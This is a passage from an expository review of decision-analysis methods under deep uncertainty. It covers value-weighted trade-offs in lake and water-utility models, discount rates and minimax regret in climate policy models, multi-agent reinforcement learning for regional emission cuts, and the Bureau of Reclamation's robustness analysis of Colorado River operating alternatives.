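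- the numbers in the model, such as the level at which pollution becomes critical;
- the form of regulation, which is either fixed in advance or adaptive, so that it tightens when pollution passes a target or comes near the critical level;
- the objectives and constraints, chosen from a list that includes lake health, total income, unemployment and inequality.

In this version, the town can also pay for job training to help people move from a traditional sector of the economy to a new one.

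Lempert and Turner put the results in a "utopia-dystopia matrix", in which each row is a strategy and each column is a worldview. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) explains in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* that the matrix shows how each worldview's preferred strategy would look if the world unfolded as another worldview expects. A cell is a utopia when the strategy is judged under the worldview that produced it, because its designers turn out to be right. The other cells show what happens when they are wrong, and some of these are dystopias.

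The reservoir example shows how to build one. Suppose the company expects the town to grow, which would cut plan C's supply score from 45 to 25. The anglers don't expect growth, but they think the fish would not survive plan A, cutting its river health score from 20 to 0. Each side accepts the engineers' other figures. The company uses a supply weight of 0.6 and the anglers use 0.5.

| Plan | Judged by the company | Judged by the anglers |
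|---|---|---|
| A, the company's choice | 62 | 45 |
| C, the anglers' choice | 47 | 62.5 |
| B | 59 | 57.5 |

Scores in the matrix can be compared only within a column, because the two sides use different weights. In the company's column, plan C is 15 points worse than plan A, and plan B is 3 points worse. In the anglers' column, A is 17.5 points worse than C, and B is 5 points worse. Each side would see the other's choice as a large loss and B as a modest one.

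Lempert and Turner use the matrix to look for strategies that people with different worldviews can endorse without adopting each other's beliefs or weights. In the example, the company can accept B because it copes with growth, and the anglers can accept it because the fish survive.

Because a column changes beliefs and values together, the matrix doesn't show which of them causes the conflict. An advisor could find out by changing one at a time. If the company kept its weight of 0.6 but accepted the anglers' view of the fish and the town's growth, A would fall to 54, while B and C would both score 59. If the anglers kept their weight of 0.5 but accepted the company's beliefs, B would come first with 57.5, followed by A with 55 and C with 52.5. Without this step, the two sides might spend a year debating the river's value, when most of their disagreement is about fish and population, which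 biologists and demographers can investigate.

If each party has its own model, someone must also decide which beliefs to admit. Linnerooth-Bayer reports Lempert and Turner's view that whoever runs the process must consider how far an argument can stray from current science before they can legitimately exclude it. Excluding a belief removes its column, so the analysis no longer represents the standpoint of the people who hold it. But admitting every belief could let a party protect its favourite plan by adopting a belief that supports it.

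### From three worldviews to 49

Three worldviews are a crude sample of what people think. Schönwandt and colleagues replaced them with 49 "value personas", each with a low, medium or high rating on four values: wealth, novelty, conformity and care for nature. They treated wealth and care for nature as opposites, and likewise novelty and conformity. No persona can have two opposites both rated high or both rated low, which leaves seven combinations for each pair and 7 × 7 = 49 personas in total.

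To run the model, Schönwandt and colleagues had to turn the ratings into objectives. They wrote a table giving 0 to 5 points for how strongly each value relates to each outcome, and used it to calculate each outcome's share of a persona's concern. For a persona that rates wealth high and the other three values medium, total income gets about 17 percent of the points and a healthy lake gets about 16. A real person who cared mainly about wealth might find it odd that the two shares are so close. The researchers calibrated the table against the three original worldviews, then adjusted it to make the personas' objectives more varied. The points are themselves value weights that the analysts chose, although the method is intended to represent other people's values.

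The links can also produce results that look like effects of policy. Every persona with purely fixed regulation did very poorly on income, and none with purely adaptive regulation did. But a high rating for nature pushed a persona towards fixed regulation and also gave it a low critical level for pollution, and that low level held back the economy. Schönwandt and colleagues point out this overlap. The result therefore can't show that fixed regulation is bad for the economy.

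Schönwandt and colleagues also reran the three original worldviews with the same parameters as Lempert and Turner and got clearly different strategies. For example, the egalitarian search returned a single strategy where Lempert and Turner had found a range. The new study used different optimisation software, and the random numbers used in the original are unknown. The searches may also have stopped too early. Schönwandt and colleagues ran 10,000 iterations, as in the original, but in their own trials at least 20,000 seemed necessary, and it took about 80,000 for every trial to settle. Two parties could therefore get different options because their searches stopped at different points, and blame each other's values. An advisor should repeat the search with new random numbers before telling people that their values lead to different plans.

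### Options that were best only in the past

All these searches find a Pareto set for particular conditions, and the set can change when the conditions do. *Screening robust water infrastructure investments and their trade-offs under global change* (Huskova, Matrosov and colleagues, 2016) examined portfolios of investments for London's water supply. About 60 percent of the portfolios that were Pareto-optimal under historical conditions failed in future scenarios. If a planner had let Londoners choose from the historical set, most of their options would have been plans that failed in those scenarios, however carefully they weighed cost against the environment.

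Retesting catches those failures, but it can't recover plans that the search has already discarded. In the reservoir example, plan B dominates plan D under present conditions. Suppose D draws partly on groundwater and would keep a supply score of 50 in a drought, while B's would fall to 35. A town worried about droughts might want D, but the search discarded it before anyone simulated a drought. Huskova and colleagues propose comparing trade-offs across several scenarios, which makes this mistake less likely but takes more computing and requires someone to choose the scenarios.

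### When the plan depends on several parties

A town council can usually carry out the plan it picks, but water utilities that share a river or a treatment plant need every member to keep to their agreement. A plan that looks robust for the group may be bad for one of them.

In *Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways*, Gold, Reed and colleagues studied six utilities in North Carolina's Research Triangle that want to invest together. They treated different definitions of robustness as rival framings that prioritize different objectives, and found that commonly used definitions can unintentionally and greatly reduce fairness across the region.

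For example, under one agreement, five utilities might meet their thresholds in 95 percent of futures and the sixth in 35 percent. Under another, all six might do so in 80 percent. An advisor that ranked agreements by average robustness would recommend the first, which averages 85 percent, even though the sixth utility's customers would run short in most of the futures tested. The average is a weighted objective that gives each town equal weight. An advisor can show the disparity by reporting robustness separately for each utility.

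Gold and colleagues also found that the utilities' weaknesses were highly interdependent, and stress the need for agreements that limit the risk each partner faces from the others' actions. Gorelick, Gold and colleagues describe in *Impact of inter-utility agreements on cooperative regional water infrastructure investment* how such risks arise even when every partner acts in good faith. Sharing a large project can cut costs, but demand may grow faster or slower than the agreement assumed. Suppose two utilities borrow money for a treatment plant, expect to use it equally, and split the repayments according to use. If one then takes only half the water it planned to, its share of the repayments falls from a half to a third. The other's share rises to two thirds, even though its own water use has not changed.

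A partner might also break the agreement deliberately when a drought makes its commitments harder to keep. The Pareto set doesn't account for this, because each point in it assumes that every partner follows the plan. *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating* notes that researchers have rarely studied how uncertainty about partners' actions affects the robustness of such plans. An advisor could rerun the simulation for each recommended agreement with one partner at a time taking more water, or investing later, than it promised. If a small departure by one utility would ruin another, the second has good reason to prefer a plan that scores lower but depends less on its neighbour.

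### Parties who exist only in the model

The researchers largely invented the parties in these studies, although Vietnamese agencies helped define the measures on the Red River. Quinn and colleagues chose the attitudes to risk and the compromise policies. Singh and colleagues invented five groups with one objective each, and say that nobody can reproduce a real negotiation without real stakeholders. If the model is right, the simulations can show that a policy would flood Hanoi or ruin a lake, but they can't show whether people who saw the trade-offs would choose differently, agree more often or regard the outcome as fair. Singh and colleagues expected that seeing the trade-offs would change decisions, but in 2015 they knew of no formal study that had tested this with the kind of display they were proposing.

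A modelled party also keeps the same preferences throughout. Linnerooth-Bayer argues that real participants often move towards each other during a deliberation, then typically move back when they return to their organisations and communities. A plan that depended on the anglers' representative changing her mind would probably lose her support after she next met the other anglers. This is a reason to favour Lempert and Turner's approach, which lets each group keep its own outlook. Linnerooth-Bayer, who has worked with residents of an Italian town on landslide risk, thinks the approach could have helped in the final negotiations there, but asks whether its technical complexity might keep some people from taking part.

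## What simulation studies of climate policy show

Many of the people climate policy will affect can't join a negotiation because they haven't been born yet. Economists represent them in integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. In a typical one, economic output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a damage function converts the temperature into lost output. Cutting emissions also costs money, so a program searches for the schedule of cuts that minimizes the combined cost over a century or more. Adding a cost in 2030 to a loss in 2130 requires a value weight, which sets how much the later loss counts.

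### How a discount rate weighs generations

Economists usually express this weight as a discount rate. In 1928 Frank Ramsey showed how to build the rate from three parts:

δ = ρ + ηg

- δ is the yearly discount rate.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption.
- ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which sets how much less people's welfare counts for each year later that they live. At zero, all generations count equally.
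- η sets how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

Research can improve the forecast of g, but the other two parameters are ethical positions. A well-known dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus was largely about ρ. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) gives Stern's value as 0.001 and Nordhaus's as 0.03. The welfare of someone living a century from now counts for about 90 percent as much as ours at Stern's value and 5 percent as much at Nordhaus's.

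If both men expect growth of 2 percent and set η at 1, Stern's discount rate is 2.1 percent and Nordhaus's is 5 percent. At Stern's rate, it is worth spending up to about $122,000 today to prevent a million dollars of damage a hundred years from now, compared with about $6,700 at Nordhaus's. Stern concluded that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply, while Nordhaus favoured slower and more modest cuts.

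The effect of η is less obvious. Someone who cares a lot about inequality will choose a high η. But if the economy keeps growing, people in 2130 will be richer than people today, so a high η makes the program spend less on their behalf. With η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, someone who uses Stern's ρ gets a discount rate of 4.1 percent, which is more than two thirds of the way to Nordhaus's.

Another person could reach the same 4.1 percent with a ρ of 2.1 percent and an η of 1. The two would support the same policy until a new forecast cut growth to 1 percent. The first person's rate would then fall to 2.1 percent and the second's to 3.1 percent. An advisor that prints only "discount rate: 4.1 percent" hides this disagreement, so it should print ρ, η and g separately.

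### Minimax regret across seven discount rates

One proposal for settling the dispute is to average the discount rates economists have used. DeCanio and colleagues object to using any single rate, and treat the rate as another point of disagreement between the parties. They pair each of six climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, and call each of the 42 pairs a "state". The climate models differ in how much warming they predict per tonne of carbon, and the most sensitive, MIROC, predicts 55 percent more than the least sensitive, GFDL.

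For each state, the team calculated the schedule of emission cuts that minimises

∫ ½(αA² + βT²)e^(−δt) dt.

A is the amount of carbon cut in year t, T is the warming in that year, α sets the cost of cutting and β sets the damage from warming. This produced 42 schedules, each ideal for one state, and adding a policy of no cuts made 43 policies to compare. The team measured each policy's regret in a state against the ideal schedule for that state, and reported it as a percentage of discounted future output. They repeated the comparison for all nine combinations of three α values and three β values.

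In all nine settings, the minimax-regret policy was based on a 2 percent discount rate. Its largest regret ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 percent of discounted output. Even if MIROC is right, peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine settings. It reached 2.2°C and 2.7°C in two of the three settings where cutting emissions costs most. The peak comes 118 to 149 years after the start. The model also allows people to remove more carbon than they emit, which they do from the twenty-second century in the team's worked example. DeCanio and colleagues call carbon removal on a meaningful scale highly speculative.

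They conclude that their analysis offers a new reason for using a discount rate of about 2 percent. That result would be remarkable if it held whichever rates were compared, because the rule would then give a discount rate without requiring a position in the ethical dispute.

### The lowest rate decides the result

With no emissions cuts, the middle values of α and β, and the Hadley climate model, climate change reduces discounted future output by 42.02 percent at a 1 percent discount rate and by 0.79 percent at a 5 percent rate. The ideal schedules lower these losses to 3.51 and 0.51 percent, so the regret of doing nothing is 38.51 percentage points at the 1 percent rate and 0.28 at the 5 percent rate. The choice made under a rule based only on the largest regret will therefore tend to depend on the states with low discount rates.

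DeCanio and colleagues published every regret value for the middle setting, so readers can check the results. The table shows regret, as a percentage of discounted output, for five of the 43 policies in four of the 42 states.

| Policy built on | 1%, MIROC | 2%, MIROC | 4%, GFDL | 7%, Hadley | Largest regret in any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, IPSL model | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
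| 2%, IPSL model (the rule's pick) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 3%, Hadley model | 1.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 5%, Hadley model | 3.19 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.19 |
| No cuts | 44.20 | 7.36 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 44.20 |

For 37 of the 43 policies, the largest regret comes from the state that pairs a 1 percent rate with MIROC. The rule picks a policy built on 3 percent if the six states with a 1 percent rate are left out, and one built on 4 percent if the 2 percent states are left out too. Each time, the chosen policy's rate is one step above the lowest remaining rate.

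By contrast, leaving out every state at the other end of the list, with a rate of 5, 6 or 7 percent, doesn't change the largest regret of any policy, so the recommendation stays the same. Nordhaus's own rate is 5 percent on the earlier assumptions about growth and η, so the rule would recommend the same policy even if nobody held his view.

The 2 percent figure depends heavily on starting the list of rates at 1 percent. DeCanio and colleagues chose the range to cover the rates that economists commonly use, and left out zero because their equations have no solution there. Adding a rate of 0.5 percent would probably have lowered the recommendation below 2 percent, while adding 8 percent would probably have changed nothing, because the regrets that matter at the upper end shrink as the rate rises. A party that wants deeper cuts can therefore gain a lot by getting one very low rate included,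 but its opponents can't gain similarly by adding a high one.

This asymmetry can be defended. Judged by their own values, people who give future generations a high weight stand to lose far more than people who don't. The rule imposes a small sacrifice on the second group to spare the first a much larger loss, and a fair-minded arbitrator might do the same. But this argument assumes that losing 1 percent of discounted output is equally serious at both discount rates, and regret depends on such choices of scale. The two groups are in effect measuring their losses against output over different periods. If output stayed constant, half of its discounted total would fall within the first 69 years at a 1 percent rate, and within the first 14 years at 5 percent.

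### Could the rule build consensus?

DeCanio and colleagues are attracted to the idea that minimax regret could help build consensus. Calculating regrets shows people with different values how each policy would turn out from their own point of view. Because the rule limits the largest shortfall anyone would see, people with incompatible preferences may accept its choice. They compare this to John Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's place in society, though they note that Rawls used a different rule. They also grant that if the public is sharply divided, it may be better to model policy as a political contest than as one planner's decision.

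The first part of this argument is sound. Someone with a 4 percent rate can look up what each policy would cost at that rate without adopting anyone else's ethics. The second part is less convincing, because in 14 of the 42 states the recommended policy has a higher regret than making no cuts. These include every state with a 7 percent rate and half of the states with a 5 percent rate. With a 5 percent rate and the Beijing climate model, for example, the recommended policy has a regret of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for doing nothing. The differences are small, but someone who thinks a policy is worse than doing nothing has little reason to join a consensus behind it.

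Nobody showed the table to such people, so their reaction is unknown. They might accept a small loss to settle the matter, or object that the rule never responds to them.

Manski, one of the three authors, has since made the more modest claim in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) that admitting uncertainty won't remove differences over values but should let people discuss them productively. His examples are two American reports from 2025. A committee of the National Academies concluded that greenhouse gas emissions harm health and welfare in the United States, but did not discuss what cutting them would cost. In a Department of Energy report, five scientists known for contrarian views warned that aggressive cuts could do more harm than good. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes", in which each side makes confident predictions from its own assumptions and plays down the harm that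 concerns the other. To fill in a table of regrets, both sides would at least have to include both the damage from emissions and the cost of cutting them.

Manski also points out that the 2022 study equated welfare with discounted world output, which ignores how welfare is distributed among people. The study's 42 states include seven discount rates, but no state gives extra weight to losses among the poor, so a dollar lost in Bangladesh always counts the same as a dollar lost in Switzerland.

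### Keeping the objectives apart

DeCanio and colleagues varied the weights within one score. Another approach is to keep the objectives separate. Marangoni, Lamontagne and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adaptive mitigation strategies hedge against extreme climate futures*, using DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model. DICE normally maximises utility, a discounted sum based on consumption per head. They kept utility as one objective and added three others: low damage, low spending on emission cuts, and little warming above 2°C. They measured the last in degree-years, so ten years at 3°C count as ten.

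The search for the Pareto set used the same evolutionary algorithm as the Red River study. Three strategies from that set show how much the choices differ.

| Strategy | Median peak warming | Expected degree-years above 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Least warming | 2.4°C | 55 |
| Highest utility | 3.8°C | about 200 |
| Lowest spending on cuts | above 6°C | about 400 |

A government that asked only for the highest utility would get the middle row. Marangoni and colleagues argue that this choice leans towards low spending and hides important trade-offs, and that a decision-maker who saw the alternatives might well prefer less damage. The 3.8°C reflects the discount rate and the other value parameters in the utility function as well as climate science.

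Even the strategy with the least warming exceeds 2°C, because the model limits how fast the world can cut emissions and allows no net removal of carbon before 2150. DeCanio and colleagues set no such limits, which may be one reason the policies they recommend lead to less warming. A reader who compared only the temperatures could mistake a difference in engineering assumptions for a difference in values.

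Marangoni and colleagues also let their strategies respond to events. Each strategy is a rule that sets the next cut from the latest temperature and how fast it has been rising, whereas in most studies, including that of DeCanio and colleagues, the program fixes the whole schedule of cuts at the start. The rule saves money if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than expected, and makes deeper cuts if it is more sensitive. For the same expected spending, one such rule lowered the chance of passing 3°C by a quarter and the chance of passing 4°C by half.

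The team then tested the rules with three damage functions and three estimates of how sensitive the climate is. In the worst combinations, adjusting policy to the observed temperature avoided losses of up to 10 percent of today's consumption. The benefit was largest for parties in the middle of the range, because a party that wants the deepest possible cuts, or none, would do the same thing at any temperature.

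Temperature measurements can't guide the choice among these adaptive strategies, though, because no measurement can determine how much weight to give future generations. The same is true of the weight on supply in the reservoir case.

### Weights between rich and poor regions

DICE treats the world as one economy. Its regional version, RICE, has 12 regions, so it has to weight people alive at the same time against each other. If an extra dollar is worth more to the poor, a program that maximises total welfare will move consumption from rich regions to poor ones where the model allows. Modellers often prevent this with Negishi weights, which give people in richer regions more weight, so that an extra dollar counts equally everywhere.

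*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) solves RICE once with Negishi weights and twice with a utilitarian welfare function, which counts everyone's welfare equally. It sets η at 1.5, so if people in one region consume four times as much as people in another, an extra dollar is worth eight times as much in the poorer region. The utilitarian function keeps that difference, while Negishi weights cancel it by giving each person in the richer region eight times the weight.

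The model still applies η across time, so it gives less weight to a dollar that goes to someone in 2100 who is richer than we are, but it makes no such adjustment for someone richer in another country today. One could defend this by arguing that a carbon price isn't meant to redistribute the world's income, but few people outside the field would guess that the model is built this way.

### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the shares

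A later model in the same family, RICE50+, divides the world into 57 regions and has separate parameters for inequality between regions and inequality over time. Ferrari et al. (2022), in *From optimal to robust climate strategies*, took 360 emission schedules that the model had already produced, each of which maximized welfare under one set of assumptions about discounting, inequality, the economy and the climate. They simulated every schedule in 90 scenarios, which combined five accounts of how society develops, six damage functions and three levels of climate sensitivity, for a total of 32,400 results.

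They judged each schedule on welfare, on the temperature in 2100, and on inequality between countries, measured by comparing output per head near the top and bottom of the global distribution. They used seven measures of robustness because different measures can rank the schedules differently. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, had ranked climate policies under different decision criteria, and Ferrari et al. conclude from that work that the criterion matters as much as preferences such as the discount rate. For each objective, they selected the schedule whose worst rank across the seven measures was best. They chose a fourth schedule, the compromise, in the same way across all the objectives.

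All four schedules cut world emissions quickly until 2050, and warming stayed below 2°C in 2100 in nearly all the simulations. People who care most about welfare, temperature or inequality could therefore support much the same global policy for the next few decades.

The schedules differ more at the regional level. Rich countries reach net zero by about 2050 under all four, so almost all the disagreement concerns poorer regions. Under the compromise, sub-Saharan Africa, Central America, the Middle East and parts of South Asia cut their emissions by 60 to 80 percent by 2050. Compared with the compromise, the welfare schedule has cuts that are 35 percent smaller in North Africa and 15 percent smaller in the Indian subcontinent, and the inequality schedule has cuts that are more than 20 percent smaller in African and Indian regions. Under the temperature schedule, nearly every region reaches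 net zero by mid-century, and even sub-Saharan Africa cuts its emissions by 70 percent.

An advisor that showed delegates only the world total could report that they nearly agreed, but a delegate from Egypt or India would need the regional breakdown to see how much was at stake. The world total hides how the work is divided among regions, much as a good regional average could hide one town's shortages in the case of the North Carolina utilities.

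Two features of the study make the global agreement look stronger than it is. First, the search covered only 360 schedules, each already the best for welfare under some set of assumptions. Second, all 360 assume that regions cooperate. Ferrari et al. excluded schedules in which regions act alone because those always did worse on temperature and inequality. They also note that the study omits payments from rich countries to poor ones, which could ease the conflict between deep emissions cuts and equality.

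### Twelve agents with one reward

Ferrari et al. could only choose among policies generated using a single score. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) tried to generate a Pareto set directly in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, JUSTICE, combines the economic part of RICE50+ with the FAIR climate model and has 12 learning agents, each representing a region. Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, each agent decides what share of its region's emissions to cut and what share of the region's output to save. It can see its region's output, damage and costs, the global temperature, and the other agents' latest cuts.

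The agents have two objectives, a low global temperature and high global output. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws 100 pairs of value weights, spread evenly over the possible trade-offs between the two objectives.
2. For each pair, it rescales the two rewards, adds them up with those weights, and trains the 12 agents to maximise the total.
3. It scores the trained policy on each objective separately and keeps it if no other policy dominates it.

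Biswas and colleagues ran this with ten random seeds, meaning ten different sets of random numbers, and were left with 22 policies. They picked three, which they called the climate, economic and compromise policies, and compared them with the single policy that RICE50+ recommends. The RICE50+ policy lay near the middle of the 22, and the compromise policy did slightly better on both objectives.

The small advantage over RICE50+ is hard to interpret. Over the long run, RICE50+ projects much lower temperatures than JUSTICE does under the compromise, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to the simpler climate model in RICE50+. One would have to run both policies through the same climate model to tell whether the advantage comes from the new training method.

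The name "compromise" also makes this policy sound fair, but the researchers selected the policy from the set themselves, and no government or island state negotiated it. Under the policy, warming passes 2°C by the end of the twenty-second century and reaches about 3.5°C by 2300. The researchers say that they make no policy recommendations, but an advisor that called this policy a compromise would be recommending it.

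The 22 policies are more limited than the term "multi-objective" suggests. Training maximises a weighted sum, so it can't aim for policies inside the convex hull. All 12 agents also receive the same reward. If a policy costs Africa one dollar and earns the United States two, the African agent's reward goes up. The agents therefore act as a single planner, and the simulation can't show how regions with their own interests would bargain. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that they knew of no other algorithm suited to their set-up.

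Like the damage score on the Red River, the temperature objective contains a value choice. The reward is 1 divided by the warming in degrees. Holding warming at 1.5°C instead of 2°C adds 0.167 to the yearly reward, while holding it at 3°C instead of 3.5°C adds only 0.048. The agents therefore gain less from preventing half a degree of warming as the world gets hotter. In most damage functions, by contrast, each further degree does more harm than the last.

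The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning reduces the weight of future rewards, much as Ramsey's δ reduces the weight of future welfare. With yearly steps, a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 1 percent and a γ of 0.95 to about 5 percent. Developers often choose γ to make training stable, but in a climate model it also determines how much future welfare counts, which Stern and Nordhaus disagree about.

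### Measuring fairness by emissions

JUSTICE has no objective for equity, so Biswas and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how equally each policy divided emissions among the 12 regions. The index runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one region accounts for all emissions. The compromise policy had the lowest average. The climate policy tended to be the most unequal of the three, possibly because it limits emissions in developing countries that still need to grow. Under RICE50+ the index rose sharply, to about 0.5 by 2100.

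It is doubtful that this makes the compromise fairer. The index counts regions equally, so Japan weighs as much as India, and it measures emissions rather than income or harm. If every region except Africa stopped emitting and let Africa continue for twenty years so that it could build hospitals and roads, many people would call the arrangement generous. Yet the index would be 0.92, the highest value possible with 12 regions. Ferrari et al. found that the best schedule for income inequality gave African and Indian regions more time to cut their emissions. An advisor that minimised the emissions index might take that time away. Biswas and colleagues agree that fair policy design needs objectives built on regional damage and costs.

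*GCAM-Gym* (2026), a more recent benchmark for AI agents that design climate policies, has a similar problem. It scores each agent by a single weighted sum of four parts: climate, cost, equity and stable electricity prices. The equity part measures only how much emissions per head vary among five regions, not inequality within regions or who pays for the policy. An agent could get a good equity score with a carbon tax that fell mainly on poor households, as long as emissions per head became more similar across regions. Developers who compete for the top score will be training their agents on these weights and this definition of fairness.

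### When the learning algorithm changes the advice

Differences between trained policies don't always come from values. Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, trained agents in a very simple model of carbon, output and knowledge of renewable energy. The agents could make renewables cheaper, slow economic growth, do both or do nothing. The team used four learning algorithms and three reward functions. The first function rewarded agents for staying far from dangerous limits, the second also penalised them for intervening, and the third gave only a reward for reaching a sustainable state or a penalty for crossing a limit.

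The policies differed with the reward, as expected, but also with the algorithm when the reward stayed the same. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that such algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. As with the unfinished searches on the lake problem, two parties could mistake a difference caused by the algorithm for a disagreement about values, so developers should use several algorithms to train policies on each reward.

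Wolf and colleagues also found that, with one of the algorithms, agents trained on each of the three rewards took the same mix of actions in their first 50 steps. They always made renewables cheaper, and about three quarters of the time they also slowed growth. An advisor could look for early steps that different rewards share, so that people who disagree about the later steps could still start together. In this model, though, the shared steps include a long period of slower growth, and none of the three rewards specifies whose income would stop rising.

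## What happened when these methods were used on the Colorado River

The Colorado River case involved real parties and a binding decision, whereas in the simulation studies researchers mostly invented the parties or chose on their behalf. The rules for operating the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were due to expire in 2026, and the US Secretary of the Interior had to replace them. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, compared the options using robustness analysis and scenario discovery. Its advice came from simulation models and the analysts who ran them. A machine-learning algorithm did one step of the work, but there was no autonomous AI advisor.

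### More claims than water

The Colorado River serves about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's final environmental statement, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The basin also has 30 federally recognised tribes. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin. Water released from Lake Powell runs through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies the Lower Basin.

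The Colorado River Compact, an agreement between the states, gives the Upper and Lower Basins 7.5 million acre-feet each a year. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres.) The negotiators thought the river carried about 18 million acre-feet a year, but the average for 2000 to 2024 was 12.9 million, according to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. Between 2020 and 2024, the Lower Basin used 6.5 million acre-feet a year, the Upper Basin 3.8 million and Mexico 1.4 million, and another 1.4 million evaporated.

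Each basin has a case. The Upper Basin can point out that it uses about half its share, and that its farmers often run short of water because they depend on each year's streamflow. The Lower Basin can reply that it also uses less than its share, and that its cities and farms have relied on that water for decades.

The central trade-off is between delivering water and keeping it in the reservoirs. Cutting deliveries hurts farms and cities now, but without cuts the reservoirs may fall so low that the dams stop working properly. Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, can't generate electricity when the lake is below 3,490 feet above sea level, and the bureau doubts that the dam could release water reliably below that level. Hoover Dam can't generate electricity when Lake Mead is below 950 feet. Near 895 feet, Mead reaches "dead pool", where water can no longer flow through the dam and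 users lose their deliveries regardless of the rules. A water user who avoids a cut this year may therefore face a larger one later.

### How the draft tested each option

The bureau first used these methods in a 2012 study of the basin's supply and demand, working with RAND. It later paid for academic research on the two reservoirs, including a 2024 study of robustness trade-offs in the basin by Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft statement of January 2026, describes the new analysis as the first in the basin to apply the methods to an actual decision across many resources. ("DMDU" stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.)

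The draft compared five alternatives:

- No Action would return roughly to the practice from before 2007, with small cuts.
- Basic Coordination contains what the bureau could do without new agreements among water users.
- Enhanced Coordination draws on ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others, and balances storage between the two lakes.
- Maximum Operational Flexibility draws on a proposal from conservation groups and has the largest cuts.
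- Supply Driven sets Lake Powell's yearly release mainly at 65 percent of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years.

The analysis had five steps:

1. The analysts collected 400 streamflow traces, each a possible sequence of river flows.
2. They combined every trace with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which made 1,200 futures.
3. They simulated every alternative in every future from 2027 to 2060, with separate models for matters such as river flow, hydropower, water temperature, fish and dust.
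4. They set performance goals and counted the futures in which each alternative met them.
5. They searched for the streamflow conditions under which each alternative failed.

The result was more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability across 17 resources.

Every performance goal had four parts. For Lake Powell they were:

- a quantity followed over time: the lake's monthly level
- a threshold: 3,500 feet, which leaves a 10-foot margin above the level where power generation stops
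- a preferred direction: above
- a frequency: 100 percent of months

The bureau measured robustness as the share of futures in which an alternative met the goal, because experts could tailor the goal to each resource. Under the draft's main assumptions, Supply Driven met the Lake Powell goal in 24 percent of the 1,200 futures.

The bureau searched with PRIM, the box-trimming algorithm, applying it to one condition at a time to keep the results easy to interpret. It tested 15 statistics of streamflow, such as the driest single year and the average over the wettest five years. For each statistic and alternative, the program tried each future's value as a dividing line. It kept the line for which the share of safe-side futures that met the goal was closest to 90 percent. The analysts then chose the statistic that best predicted failure, on average, across the alternatives.

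For the 3,500-foot goal, the best predictor was the average flow during the driest ten years. Under Supply Driven, the line between meeting and missing the goal was 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The bureau concluded that Lake Powell would probably drop below 3,500 feet under Supply Driven unless the future was wetter than the recent past. People who disagree about the climate can all use this result by comparing 11.9 million with the flow they expect.

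The 90 percent rule reflects a judgement about errors. It limits false reassurance to about one in ten of the futures on the safe side, while false alarms affect only the choice of statistic. A 99 percent rule would generally have put the lines at higher flows and made the alternatives look more vulnerable. A dam operator might prefer that, but a farmer who would lose water to an unnecessary cut might not.

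### What the final statement found

The states had still not agreed when the bureau published the final statement in July 2026, so the bureau added its own preferred alternative. This ten-year framework sets limits on cuts and releases and leaves the detailed rules to be set later, usually two years at a time. To compare it with the other alternatives, the bureau wrote a plausible set of rules within the limits and simulated them.

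The final statement also examines the near term more closely. Under Supply Driven, Lake Powell will probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once if the river averages less than 12.5 million acre-feet a year from 2027 to 2036. This threshold isn't directly comparable with the draft's 11.9 million, which was for the driest ten years in a 34-year simulation. The river averaged 12.1 million from 2016 to 2025, so another decade like that would be below the new threshold. The threshold is 10.1 million for the preferred alternative and 8.1 million for Maximum Operational Flexibility. No ten-year period on record has been as dry as either of these, though the bureau expects the decade ending in 2026 to set a new low of about 11.5 million.

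The table gives results from the final statement. Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year, and the cuts include the bureau's modelling assumptions about Mexico. The lake columns show the percentage of futures in which the lake stays above the stated level in every month from 2027 to 2039. The last column is the median yearly release from Lake Powell in critically dry conditions.

| Alternative | Largest planned cut | Powell above 3,500 feet | Mead above 975 feet | Release when critically dry |
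|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 6.36 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 6.92 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 6.04 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 5.11 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 6.00 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 5.61 |

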